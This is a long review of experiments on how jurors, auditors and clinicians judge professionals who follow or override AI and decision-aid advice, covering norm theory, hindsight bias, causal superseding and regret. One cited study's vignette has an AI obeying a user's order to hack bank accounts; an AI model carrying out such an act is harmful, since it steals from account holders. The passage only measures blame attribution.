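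A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much jurors think the patient should receive. In Arkes and colleagues' filmed trial, defying a decision aid did not reliably change the verdict but was associated with heavier punishment. In the radiology experiments, a large effect on verdicts could become a smaller effect on awards if jurors who think the radiologist was only slightly at fault award less.

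Participants could not divide the blame either. They could only side with or against the radiologist, while a real lawsuit might also name the hospital or the company that made the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 US mock jurors divided fault among a victim, the user of an AI system, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. After learning that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often shifted its share to the victim or the user.

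If jurors in a radiology case did the same, they could blame a radiologist who agreed with a faulty AI even though they would rather blame the AI. The protection a radiologist gets from following the AI might then depend on whether the verdict form lists anyone else to blame. The radiology experiments cannot test this, because participants could find only the radiologist at fault.

In a later phase of the same experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their division of fault into compensation. They rarely changed their division as a result. When they did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the legal rule. Jurors' explanations of their verdicts may therefore not reveal why an AI's flag affected them.

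Real verdicts cannot yet fill these gaps. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and the terms are seldom public. The experiments could still influence those settlements, because lawyers on both sides bargain based on what they think a jury would do. A hospital that expects jurors to punish a doctor for overriding an AI may pay more to settle such a claim.

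## Whether "if only" thoughts explain the verdicts

Mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who misses a brain bleed if an AI system has flagged it. According to norm theory, jurors think "if only the radiologist had gone with the AI", and this thought makes the override look like the cause of the harm. But other explanations don't require that thought.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the flag was evidence that the scan might be abnormal. A radiologist who saw it could more easily foresee the harm, so the mistake is harder to excuse. Overriding the flag can also make the radiologist look careless or too proud to take advice from a machine, which jurors may dislike. Hindsight bias could contribute too, because jurors who know about the bleed may think the flag was obviously right.

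Another possibility is that overriding an algorithm looks like an action, while following it looks like not intervening. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists this preference for naming actions as causes separately from the effect of normality. It is the weakest explanation here, because a radiologist has to write a report whether or not she follows the algorithm, and because Prentice and Koehler's mock jurors cared whether a treatment was unconventional but not whether the doctor had switched to it.

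Kadous (1996), in *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, distinguished hindsight effects, in which people think an outcome was likelier than it was, from outcome effects, in which they rate a person worse because things went badly. In her experiment on auditors, knowing the outcome biased jurors' estimates of how probable the loss had been and their view of how much work an auditor should do in general. Together these two biases accounted for the effect of the outcome on how jurors rated the auditor. A juror who learns of the bleed might therefore raise the standard for what any radiologist should do with a flag, and this effect of the outcome would look like an effect of the AI.

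### Why the norm and the warning arrive together

In a yes-or-no case, a professional who wrongly overrides the AI has always rejected correct advice, which is never true of one who wrongly agrees with it. Recruiting more jurors therefore can't separate the effect of overriding the AI from the effect of rejecting correct advice.

A case with a third possible answer can test whether "if only" thoughts explain the verdicts. Suppose a patient has a clot, the software suggests an infection, and the physician treats a tumour. The physician is wrong, but following the software's advice would have failed too. If jurors still blame this physician more than a physician who had no software, the reason can't be that following the advice would have saved the patient. The radiology experiments contain no case like this.

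### Reliability, error rates and double reading

Lowe and colleagues' jurors penalized an auditor for overriding a reliable aid but hardly at all for overriding an unreliable one. Evidence and norm theory can both explain this. Hindsight bias explains it less easily, because the unreliable aid had also been right on this occasion, so its warning should have looked obvious afterwards too. Rufus's jurors ignored the reliability of a tax aid, which is closer to what hindsight bias would predict.

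Mock jurors who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms judged an override more leniently than the evidence explanation predicts. Norm theory explains their leniency better. If half the flagged scans are normal, clearing one is routine, so jurors have no exceptional decision to imagine undone. Norm theory loses this advantage if the jurors wrongly took "50%" to mean that the flag was worthless.

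The double-reading experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, supports the carelessness explanation. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had also read the scan before seeing the AI's flag, and the evidence and hindsight explanations can't account for this. Norm theory could explain it by saying that the extra reading removes one possible regret, "if only the radiologist had looked again". But the theory depends on how easily jurors can imagine the radiologist agreeing with the AI, and the extra reading doesn't make that harder to imagine.

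So jurors seem to respond to how strong the warning was and to how carefully the radiologist worked. Neither response requires "if only" thoughts, although such thoughts could add to both.

### From abnormal acts to causes

Philosophers and psychologists have more directly tested one step of the norm-theory argument, that breaking a norm makes an act seem more of a cause. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues discuss a well-known example in *The good, the bad, and the timely*. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a shared supply, although only the assistant is allowed to, and later none are left. People say that the professor caused the shortage more than the assistant did, even though their acts were equally typical and contributed equally to it.

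Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that this sensitivity to norms is a clue to what the concept of a cause is for. Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock later developed the idea into a more exact theory. According to *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, their theory holds that people call something a cause if they can picture a world, more normal than the real one, in which its absence would have prevented the outcome. An arsonist's match therefore counts as a cause of a fire, but the oxygen in the air does not, because a world without oxygen is not more normal than the real one. A radiologist's decision to override an AI would count as a cause of a patient's death if following the AI is normal and would have saved the patient.

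In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock add that people often substitute statistical norms for prescriptive ones, and vice versa. Jurors who hear that radiologists usually follow the AI may therefore conclude, without noticing the inference, that radiologists should follow it.

Perhaps people instead decide who is to blame first, and then exaggerate that person's causal role. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, tested this with a story about two employees, Billy and Suzy, who log on to a central computer at the same moment and unexpectedly cause some emails to be deleted. In some versions the company had forbidden Billy to log on at that time, and in others it had allowed him to. The emails contained either dangerous viruses or important customer information.

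Participants rated Billy's causal role at 5.98 out of 7 when he had broken the rule and 3.97 when he had not. Whether the deletion was good or bad made no significant difference. A wish to blame Billy can't easily explain why breaking the rule made him seem more of a cause even when the outcome was good. By analogy, a radiologist whose unusual override turns out well should also seem more responsible for the result.

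Participants judged Suzy to be less of a cause when Billy broke the rule, even though she had done nothing different. Kominsky and colleagues call this causal superseding. It also occurred without any wrongdoing, in a game that a player won by flipping heads and rolling above a certain number with two dice. Participants rated the coin's causal role at 5.19 out of 7 when almost any roll would do, but at 2.88 when the player needed a double six. When either the coin or the dice alone could win the game, the difficulty of the roll didn't affect the coin's rating.

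Superseding might help explain why following an AI sometimes protects a radiologist. If both miss a bleed, and a flag from the AI would have made the radiologist look again, the harm required both mistakes. If the AI rarely misses anything, its mistake is the more abnormal one and should make the radiologist's seem less important. This could explain why mock jurors who learned that the AI rarely cleared an abnormal scan were more lenient towards a radiologist who had agreed with it, though they may simply have inferred that the bleed was hard to see.

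In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2021) consider a related model in which the effect of one abnormal factor depends on how abnormal the others are. If that is right, the penalty for overriding may depend on how unusually the AI, the emergency team and the hospital had behaved, so a penalty measured in one case may not apply to another.

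### Making people imagine an alternative

In most of these experiments, researchers changed the norm and inferred that people's thoughts had changed. Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, changed the thoughts directly. Participants read about a professor and an assistant who each take a pencil from a vending machine with several levers. Both are allowed to take pencils, and the levers they use work properly, but a student who later needs a pencil for a test can't get one.

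Before judging the cause, one group of participants described how the professor might not have taken a pencil, another described how the lever the professor pulled might have worked differently, and a third just retold the story. The table shows each group's average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with two statements about the cause.

| What participants described | "The professor caused the problem" | "The lever caused the problem" |
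|---|---|---|
| The professor acting differently | 33.0 | 10.1 |
| The lever working differently | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| The story as it happened | 18.2 | 8.6 |

Participants who imagined part of the story happening differently gave that part a higher causal rating. Because nobody in the story had broken a norm, this is the best evidence that "if only" thoughts can change a judgment as well as accompany it.

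However, even the highest rating was only a third of the way up the scale, and it concerned cause rather than blame. Describing how the professor might have acted also draws more attention to the professor than retelling the story does. A better comparison group would think just as hard about what the professor actually did. *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) used this kind of comparison in three experiments that asked about blame and control as well as cause.

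A change in causal judgment may not matter much to a verdict. In the chemotherapy experiments by Tacconelli and colleagues, participants read that nobody disputed that the physician's decision had harmed the patient, and they judged only whether the decision was reasonable. If overrides attract blame only because they seem more causal, settling causation should have removed the effect. Overriding the AI still lowered the reasonableness ratings, at least when the AI had recommended the standard dose. Either participants did not separate causation from reasonableness, or the AI's advice affected their view of the decision in another way.

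### Auditors who looked for the fraud and missed it

In *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability*, Andrew Reffett (2007) studied professional liability in a case where nobody overrode any advice. Auditors sometimes meet at the start of an audit to think of ways the client could be committing fraud. Reffett used norm theory and attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour, to predict that jurors would be more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if they had identified it at such a meeting, and more likely still if they had also investigated the risk. Both predictions held under certain conditions.

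In Reffett's 2010 article, when each participant read only one version of the case, participants were more likely to find the auditors liable if the auditors had identified and investigated the fraud risk than if they had done neither. When the same participants later compared different levels of investigation side by side, they were less likely to hold auditors who had investigated liable. They apparently did not endorse their original reaction once the comparison made it visible. Real jurors judge a single case, so they would probably never notice that they were reacting this way.

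These results are a problem for the carelessness explanation, because the auditors who investigated had done more work. Norm theory can explain them, because it is easy to imagine auditors finding the fraud when they were already looking in the right place. But the evidence explanation also fits part of the result, because auditors who had identified the risk knew about it. Reffett (2014) therefore separated identifying a risk from investigating it in *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks on Evaluators' Assessments*. Each could increase judgments of negligence on its own, apparently through different processes, so knowing about a risk is not the whole explanation.

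Extra work seems to have hurt the auditors and helped the radiologist who read the scan twice. Perhaps investigating a particular fraud makes it seem that the auditors came close to finding it, while an independent first reading makes the radiologist's error seem honest. Nobody has tested this explanation. For now, a professional can't assume that a record of extra checks will make a failed override look better.

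### What makes jurors stop second-guessing

Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020), in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability*, tried to make jurors less harsh towards auditors who had missed a fraud. In two experiments they tested three interventions:

- a rule that forbade jurors to second-guess judgments that auditors had made in good faith and on a reasonable basis
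- a disclosure in the audit report that drew attention to the disputed area
- training in which jurors learned and applied the legal concept of negligence before hearing the case

All three interventions made jurors think the audit firm was less culpable. This effect was partly explained by how easy jurors thought the fraud had been to detect, and by whether they thought the auditors had quietly gone along with what the managers were doing.

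The belief that the fraud was easy to detect is closer to foreseeability or hindsight, and the belief that the auditors acquiesced is a criticism of their conduct, so neither is an "if only" thought. "If only" thinking could still contribute to the first belief, because jurors who easily imagine the auditors finding the fraud may conclude that it was easy to find. To check, researchers would have to measure both how readily jurors imagined this alternative and how detectable they judged the fraud.

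The rule and the training reduced the number of jurors who found against the auditors, but those who still did so awarded higher damages than jurors who had received neither. Brown and colleagues had predicted this as reactance, a tendency to push back against a restriction. But awards could also rise without reactance, because if the interventions persuade the more lenient jurors to side with the auditors, those who still find against them will be a harsher group.

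### Advice that contains no warning

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some first read advice to choose one of these options, written by either GPT-4 or another person, and others received no advice. Everyone knew exactly how many points each option would give them and the charity, so those who ignored the advice were not ignoring evidence about the outcome.

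The researchers then let 633 American adults punish these choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points, which were worth real money, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice. The table gives the average number of points spent, combining AI and human advice.

| | No advice | Followed the advice | Defied the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish choice | 5.41 | 4.34 | 6.12 |
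| Generous choice | 1.92 | 1.73 | 2.23 |

For selfish choices, defying the advice increased punishment by 0.71 points and following it reduced punishment by 1.07 points. Advice can therefore change punishment even when it contains no warning, which the evidence explanation does not predict. Norm theory gave some reason to expect the increase to be larger than the reduction, but here the reduction was at least as large.

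The generous choices are harder for norm theory to explain. When someone gave money to charity after being advised to keep it, the charity benefited, so evaluators had no bad outcome to wish had been different. They still punished that person slightly more than someone who had been equally generous without advice. Some of the penalty seems to be a reaction to going against the advice, regardless of the outcome.

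Evaluators spent 1.78 points more on defiance than on compliance when the choice was selfish, and 0.50 points more when it was generous. Leib and colleagues infer that the penalty for defiance is larger for selfish choices rather than fixed. In percentage terms the two gaps are closer, at 41% and 29%.

Leib and colleagues prefer an explanation from attribution theory. On this account, people attribute a selfish choice partly to the adviser if it follows selfish advice, but to the chooser's character if it goes against generous advice. The same reasoning could apply to a radiologist whose override seems to express a firm personal conviction. However, every evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice, adviser and choice. As with side-by-side vignettes, this may have made the advice matter more than it would in a single case.

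### Human and machine advisers

Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to punishment. Evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points punishing selfish people who had followed AI advice and 4.35 punishing those who had followed human advice. For defying generous advice, the averages were 6.03 when the adviser was an AI and 6.21 when it was a human. When the chooser had followed the advice, evaluators assigned more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but only by about two points on a 100-point scale.

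Human recommendations can also influence verdicts. *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence* (Grenier, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) found that jurors moved towards the conclusion of a court-appointed expert, depending on how credible they thought the expert was. These experts judged the auditors afterwards and did not advise them during the audit. But an expert's credibility is roughly equivalent to a decision aid's reliability, so people may weigh both kinds of recommendation as evidence.

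Working with an AI may change how much responsibility a person is given for a shared mistake. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants considered two-member teams that had made a mistake in processing bank loans. They divided responsibility between a human employee and a partner that was either another employee or an AI. Participants consistently gave the employee a larger share when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that employee.

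In the second experiment, with 602 participants, the difference was about 12 points out of 100. About five of those points were statistically linked to the belief that the human had more autonomy than the AI. The researchers measured this belief rather than changing it, so it may not have caused the difference. If people do think this way, agreeing with an AI should protect a professional less than agreeing with a colleague. But these participants knew only that the team had erred, not whether the employee had followed or overruled the AI.

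Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured causality, blame, foreseeability and counterfactual judgments together. In one of their stories, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. They also rated the user as better able to foresee the outcome (81 to 52). But they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI.

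A large difference in blame can therefore exist without any difference in this kind of counterfactual judgment. But the researchers asked how likely the harm would have been without each party, not how easily people could imagine that alternative, so the result is weaker evidence against norm theory than it first appears. People can agree that two contributions were equally necessary and still find one much easier to imagine differently.

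Foreseeability matched blame better in that story, but not everywhere. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts, participants rated the human 29 points higher than the AI on blame but only 11 points higher on foreseeability. They rated the human's blame at about 87, compared with about 94 when the AI had only told the human to make money and the human thought of the hacking. Obeying a machine does little to reduce blame when the act is plainly wrong. It may reduce blame more for a missed bleed, which is an honest mistake.

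### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the warning. Mock jurors would read about a physician whose software identifies the most likely of three diseases. The physician orders treatment for a different one, and the patient dies. Because the physician has to order a treatment either way, overriding the software is no more of an act than following it.

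The experiment would vary three things. Jurors would read that the physician's colleagues follow the software in either nine cases out of ten or two out of ten. The software would have named either the correct disease or the third, equally wrong one. Some jurors would judge the decision before learning what happened to the patient, and others afterward. A separate group would read about a physician with no software, as a baseline. The explanations predict different penalties for overriding the software.

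| Explanation | If colleagues usually follow the software | If the software was wrong too | If jurors don't yet know the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If only" thoughts | Larger than if they rarely do | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evidence of risk | The same | As large as if it was right | As large as afterwards |
| Carelessness or arrogance | Much the same | Remains | Remains |
| Hindsight bias | The same | Little or none | None |
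| Overriding as an act | None | None | None |

The evidence explanation predicts a penalty for overriding the software even when the software was wrong, because ignoring a generally accurate tool carried the same known risk either way. The carelessness explanation makes similar predictions. To separate them, another version of the scenario should have the physician re-examine the patient before overriding. The extra care should reduce blame for carelessness without changing the strength of the software's warning.

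Both groups should see the same record of the software's past successes and failures, so that a low rate doesn't make it seem inaccurate. The group with the low rate could also read that the hospital installed the software only last month, which would explain the rate without implying poor quality. Jurors should then estimate the software's accuracy. If the two groups still give different estimates, their beliefs about accuracy could explain any difference in blame.

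The experiment would have to be larger than the ones on radiologists. Suppose 60% of jurors find against the physician when colleagues rarely follow the software, and 70% when they usually do. Researchers would need roughly 360 jurors in each of these two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Jurors may treat what colleagues usually do as a sign of what a physician ought to do, so even a clear effect of colleagues' behaviour would not prove that "if only" thoughts produced it. Researchers should therefore ask separate groups to complete an "if only" sentence about each version and to say what the physician should have done. If the high rate changes what people think the physician should have done, but not how often they imagine the physician following the software, the jurors are probably enforcing a rule.

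## What professionals expect and do when they disagree with advice

Mock jurors judge an override after it has gone wrong, but the professional has to decide beforehand and can only guess how much regret or blame a bad outcome would bring. A radiologist who expects a jury to punish her for clearing a scan the algorithm flagged may report a bleed she doesn't think is there, even if the jury would have forgiven her.

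### Regret in an office where everyone uses AI

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying the norm directly. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis for a client. In the scenario, they could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Unsure which to do, they walked around the office and noticed what others usually did on similar projects. Participants then read which option they had picked and that the client was disappointed with the report.

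The researchers varied whether people in the office usually asked the analyst or the AI, whether those people were colleagues or a manager, and whether the new employee did the same. Each participant read one of the eight versions and answered five questions about regret. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

The researchers recruited UK residents through the survey site Prolific, without selecting them by profession. They kept 245 of the 316 who finished, dropping those who misremembered the story or read it implausibly fast. The scores therefore measure how members of the public think they would feel in an analyst's place.

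| What the employee saw | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues ask the analyst | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| The manager asks the analyst | 4.30 | 3.28 |
| Colleagues use AI | 3.82 | 3.10 |
| The manager uses AI | 4.01 | 3.42 |

Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that going against the norm increases regret, by 0.25 points on average. Almost all of that increase comes from people who used AI. With managers and colleagues combined, their regret score was 4.32 where others asked the analyst and 3.90 where others used AI. Participants who asked the analyst regretted it only slightly more where others used AI (3.25) than where others also asked the analyst (3.19).

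The argument about overrides depends on the second of those effects. The experiment doesn't support that effect or rule it out, since the margin of error on the 0.06-point difference is about 0.3 points. But even where everyone else used AI, participants regretted using it more than they regretted asking the analyst.

This may depend on the setting. Kornowicz and colleagues adapted their design from earlier experiments, which included medical decisions and sports betting. In those experiments, breaking the norm raised regret more than using an algorithm did, and people came to prefer algorithms once algorithms were the norm. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that higher stakes may lead to stronger regret.

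The lopsided result could fit norm theory if a sentence about one office's habits is not enough to make AI seem normal to someone who has always asked people for help. Participants may instead have thought that the analyst would give better help, in which case a bad report would seem avoidable if the employee used AI but unlucky if she asked the analyst.

The employee also never rejects advice. She chooses whom to ask and doesn't find out what the other would have said. She is more like a physician who never opens a diagnostic program than a radiologist who clears a scan that a program has flagged.

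Whether the employee had watched a manager or colleagues made no significant difference. The researchers did not mention what the manager approved of, to isolate the descriptive norm. A new employee might still take a manager's habit as a hint about what she ought to do.

### What participants wrote about their choice

Participants also wrote about what had influenced the decision and how they would justify it to their manager. Norms came up in 61 answers to the first question. One participant, explaining why they regretted the choice, began with "Going against what was standard company procedure". Another 43 answers were about appearances, such as the worry that colleagues would think less of someone for using AI. This fear of disapproval doesn't require anyone to imagine a better report.

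The most common theme, in 66 answers, was that an expert produces better work. Participants who had asked the analyst mentioned this more often, while those who had used AI expressed regret more often. This favours the idea that regret depended on which helper people thought was better.

Participants who had asked the analyst in an office that used AI could also blame the analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues found that this theme recurred particularly in that situation, and it may explain why participants felt so little regret about breaking the AI norm. A radiologist who clears a flagged scan on her own judgment has no analyst to blame, so she might regret it more than these participants did.

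The researchers also suggest, less convincingly, that people find it harder to blame a machine. In the answers about how to justify the decision, 97 mentioned overestimating the AI and 91 mentioned overestimating the analyst.

In a smaller experiment on regret after following bad advice, *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) described a shopper who means to buy one phone, buys another on the suggestion of either a shop clerk or an algorithm, and later realises that the first would have been better. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ significantly between the two advisers. Participants felt less responsible for the choice after the algorithm's suggestion (6.6 out of 10, against 8.4 after the clerk's), but the difference was significant only when they imagined themselves a year later.

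Only 38 of the 85 participants remained after exclusions, and none of them read about a shopper who ignored the advice. The finding also conflicts with that of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants held a person more responsible for a shared mistake when the partner was an AI. It is still unclear whether a machine's advice makes someone who follows it feel less guilty.

### What clinicians say they are afraid of

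Clinicians interviewed about AI worry about overriding it. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians at one US health system in early 2022. The interviews used hypothetical cases, including a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. One family physician imagined talking to a flagged patient, judging that there was no acute danger, and then learning that the patient had died. The physician's concern was whether the flag would make the physician liable.

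Others were just as worried about following advice. A psychiatrist in the same interviews said that if a doctor trusts the machine and the patient dies, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist expected to be liable after following a harmful recommendation, and said that the lack of legal answers made each such decision feel "like standing on sand". People with both fears have no obvious reason to prefer following the advice, and may prefer not to use the tool at all.

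It is hard to tell how common the fear of overriding is. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 health professionals raised the legal implications of not following a recommendation. Another 2 thought AI would help them by giving a clearer record of why they had chosen a treatment. These counts include only people who brought up the subject in conversation, so the other 15 may have had the same worries without mentioning them.

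There is also no settled prescriptive norm that clinicians should follow AI, at least among respondents to a survey in Wales, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*. Patients and clinicians wanted clinicians to be free to reject AI recommendations, but the survey also recorded worries that they would do so without good reason. Some health professionals feared that patients would use the AI against them.

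Clinicians have some reason to fear each other's judgment. In a study by Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians who played the role of court experts judged a colleague less favorably for overriding the AI.

Professionals already override some tools routinely, though. One family physician in Stroud's study complained of "alarms and warnings all the time that I just quickly click through". A doctor with that habit might regret dismissing one of these alerts much less than a warning from a tool that gives two a year.

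None of these clinicians was describing an override that had ended in harm, and there is almost no direct evidence on regret after real overrides. Neither these interviews and surveys nor the experiments with auditors and physicians described below measured how professionals felt after overriding a working tool and turning out to be wrong. Bail records contain real overrides, but they don't show how the judges felt about them.

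Such evidence would be hard to collect. A doctor who faces a lawsuit has good reason to keep quiet, and one who knows the outcome may misremember how sure she was when she made the decision. For now, the claim that professionals regret a bad outcome more after overriding advice than after following it is extrapolated from people's responses to imagined situations.

### Auditors who expect to be sued

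The evidence on behaviour is better. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) ran an experiment with 118 audit practitioners, varying litigation risk (the chance of a lawsuit over the audit) and control risk (the chance that the client's own checks would miss an error). The auditors relied more on a decision aid when either risk was high. When both were high, the threat of a lawsuit made them think more about whether they could defend their judgment legally, which increased their reliance on the aid even as their confidence in the quality of their judgments fell.

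A seminar abstract, *Auditors & Decision Aids*, appears to describe the same experiment, and adds that the researchers had deliberately made the aid's recommendation unrealistic. When both risks were high, the auditors still seemed to defer to it. Those who relied heavily on the aid had little confidence in their final decisions, but believed that using it would help them defend those decisions in court.

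Reliance that rises while confidence falls fits the idea that people follow advice because they can defend it. But riskier audits are also harder, and an auditor who doubts her ability to judge one has an honest reason to rely on a tool. The belief about court supports the defensive explanation, though people can also come up with such a reason after the decision. Doubts about the tool can also outweigh the fear of a lawsuit. The same auditors said that reliance on decision aids in practice was fairly low, mainly because people were unsure how accurate the aids were and had no refresher training.

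The defence might also fail. In Lowe and colleagues' study, jurors were more lenient towards an auditor who had relied on a good aid, but only slightly more lenient if the aid was poor. A plaintiff's lawyer could easily show that an unrealistic recommendation came from a poor aid.

The auditors' worry about court is also a worry about blame, which can differ from regret, as the hitchhiker vignette showed. An auditor who followed the unrealistic advice against her own judgment might be safer in front of a jury but regret her decision more.

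### Having to explain only the disagreements

An organisation can make following advice the expected course, without telling anyone to follow it, by asking for reasons when people don't. In *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, a study aimed at auditing, Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001) compared three rules: people had to justify none of their decisions, all of them, or only those that disagreed with the aid.

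Requiring reasons for every decision improved performance when people had no aid, but when they had one, it improved neither their performance nor their agreement with it. Requiring reasons only for disagreement increased agreement with the aid in every condition the researchers tested. The results also partly supported the idea that this led to better performance than requiring reasons for every decision.

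Agreement increased because only disagreement needed a justification. If writing down reasons had made people think harder, and thinking harder had led them to accept the advice, then having to justify every decision should have increased agreement too. The requirement could work through effort, since people who follow the advice avoid writing an explanation. People could also infer from the requirement that somebody expects them not to override the advice.

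These results don't show whether effort or expectation led people to agree with the advice more often. A study could separate the two by giving people who follow the advice an unrelated form that takes just as long to fill in. If they still agreed more often, the signal about what is expected would be the more likely cause. An explanation based on norm theory requires that signal. It also requires that people feel worse about a failed override under this rule, which could be tested by measuring regret rather than agreement.

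Jones and colleagues suggest that managers adopt the rule, or programmers build it into the software, if they want a decision aid to have more influence. Whether that is wise depends on the aid, because the rule discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. An organisation that later checks how often its staff agree with the aid could also easily mistake agreement caused by its own form for trust.

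Written reasons can also protect a professional. A radiologist who has recorded why she cleared a flagged scan can show a court her reasons, so the form that discourages her from overriding may also make an override easier to defend. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and that "the system recommended it" should not count as a reason. This is closer to the rule that people justify every decision, which did not push them towards the aid. The review also cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

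### Following because the advice seems right

Professionals also follow bad advice because they believe it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments, the first with 105 physicians and the second with 118. The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a new drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

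The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
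|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the AI produced misleading evidence in its favour. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. Anyone who counted recoveries would think the AI was right, but the gap arose because physicians treated more patients in the first group. To detect this, they had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups.

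The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet rated the drug moderately effective for that group.

The physicians' behaviour can be explained without fear of blame or regret. Nobody in these experiments could sue them, and no colleague was watching. Their effectiveness ratings also moved with the AI's labels, so they apparently believed much of what they acted on. The auditors, by contrast, relied on the aid more while trusting their own decisions less.

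In the first experiment, physicians also rated how reliable the AI's classification had been. If belief in the AI drove their decisions, those who rated it more reliable should have followed it more closely, but the researchers found no sign of this. The rating came from a single question at the end of the task, which may have been too crude to detect the difference.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the physicians' medical knowledge was no help, and they did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also routinely use classification systems that they have good reason not to challenge. These are fair reasons to defer in the first few decisions, but they are weaker by the fiftieth patient.

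When a tool is good, following its advice is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to its answer in 79% of them. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they switched and in only 32% of those where they did not. Professors switched in 66% of their disagreements with the AI, less often than residents did, but fewer than half of the professors' overrides were correct. Their lower switching rate might seem to fit norm theory, which expects insiders to be more at ease with overriding.

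Professionals can also agree with a wrong AI by coincidence rather than deference, so studies of whether they follow advice need a comparison group without the aid just as much as studies of blame do. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was wrong (57%). Physicians who never saw the suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 such consultations (40%), and the difference could be due to chance.

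Clinicians' trust in advice does not always match whether they accept it, a pattern that defensive following would predict. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The averages can't show whether participants accepted advice they doubted or whether those who accepted it were the ones who didn't doubt it. To find out, researchers would need to ask each clinician for a private diagnosis as well as an official one, and lead some of them to expect a colleague or a court to review the official record. If the two diagnoses differed more often among clinicians expecting a review, with the official one closer to the AI's, those clinicians would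 be following advice they did not believe.

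## Bail recommendations and the cost of departing from them

A clinician who follows advice she doesn't believe acts as if departing from it had a downside of its own. Bail records are a good place to look for that downside because judges decide many thousands of similar cases, and a change in the law can attach a recommendation to only some of them.

### A model in which advice changes the stakes

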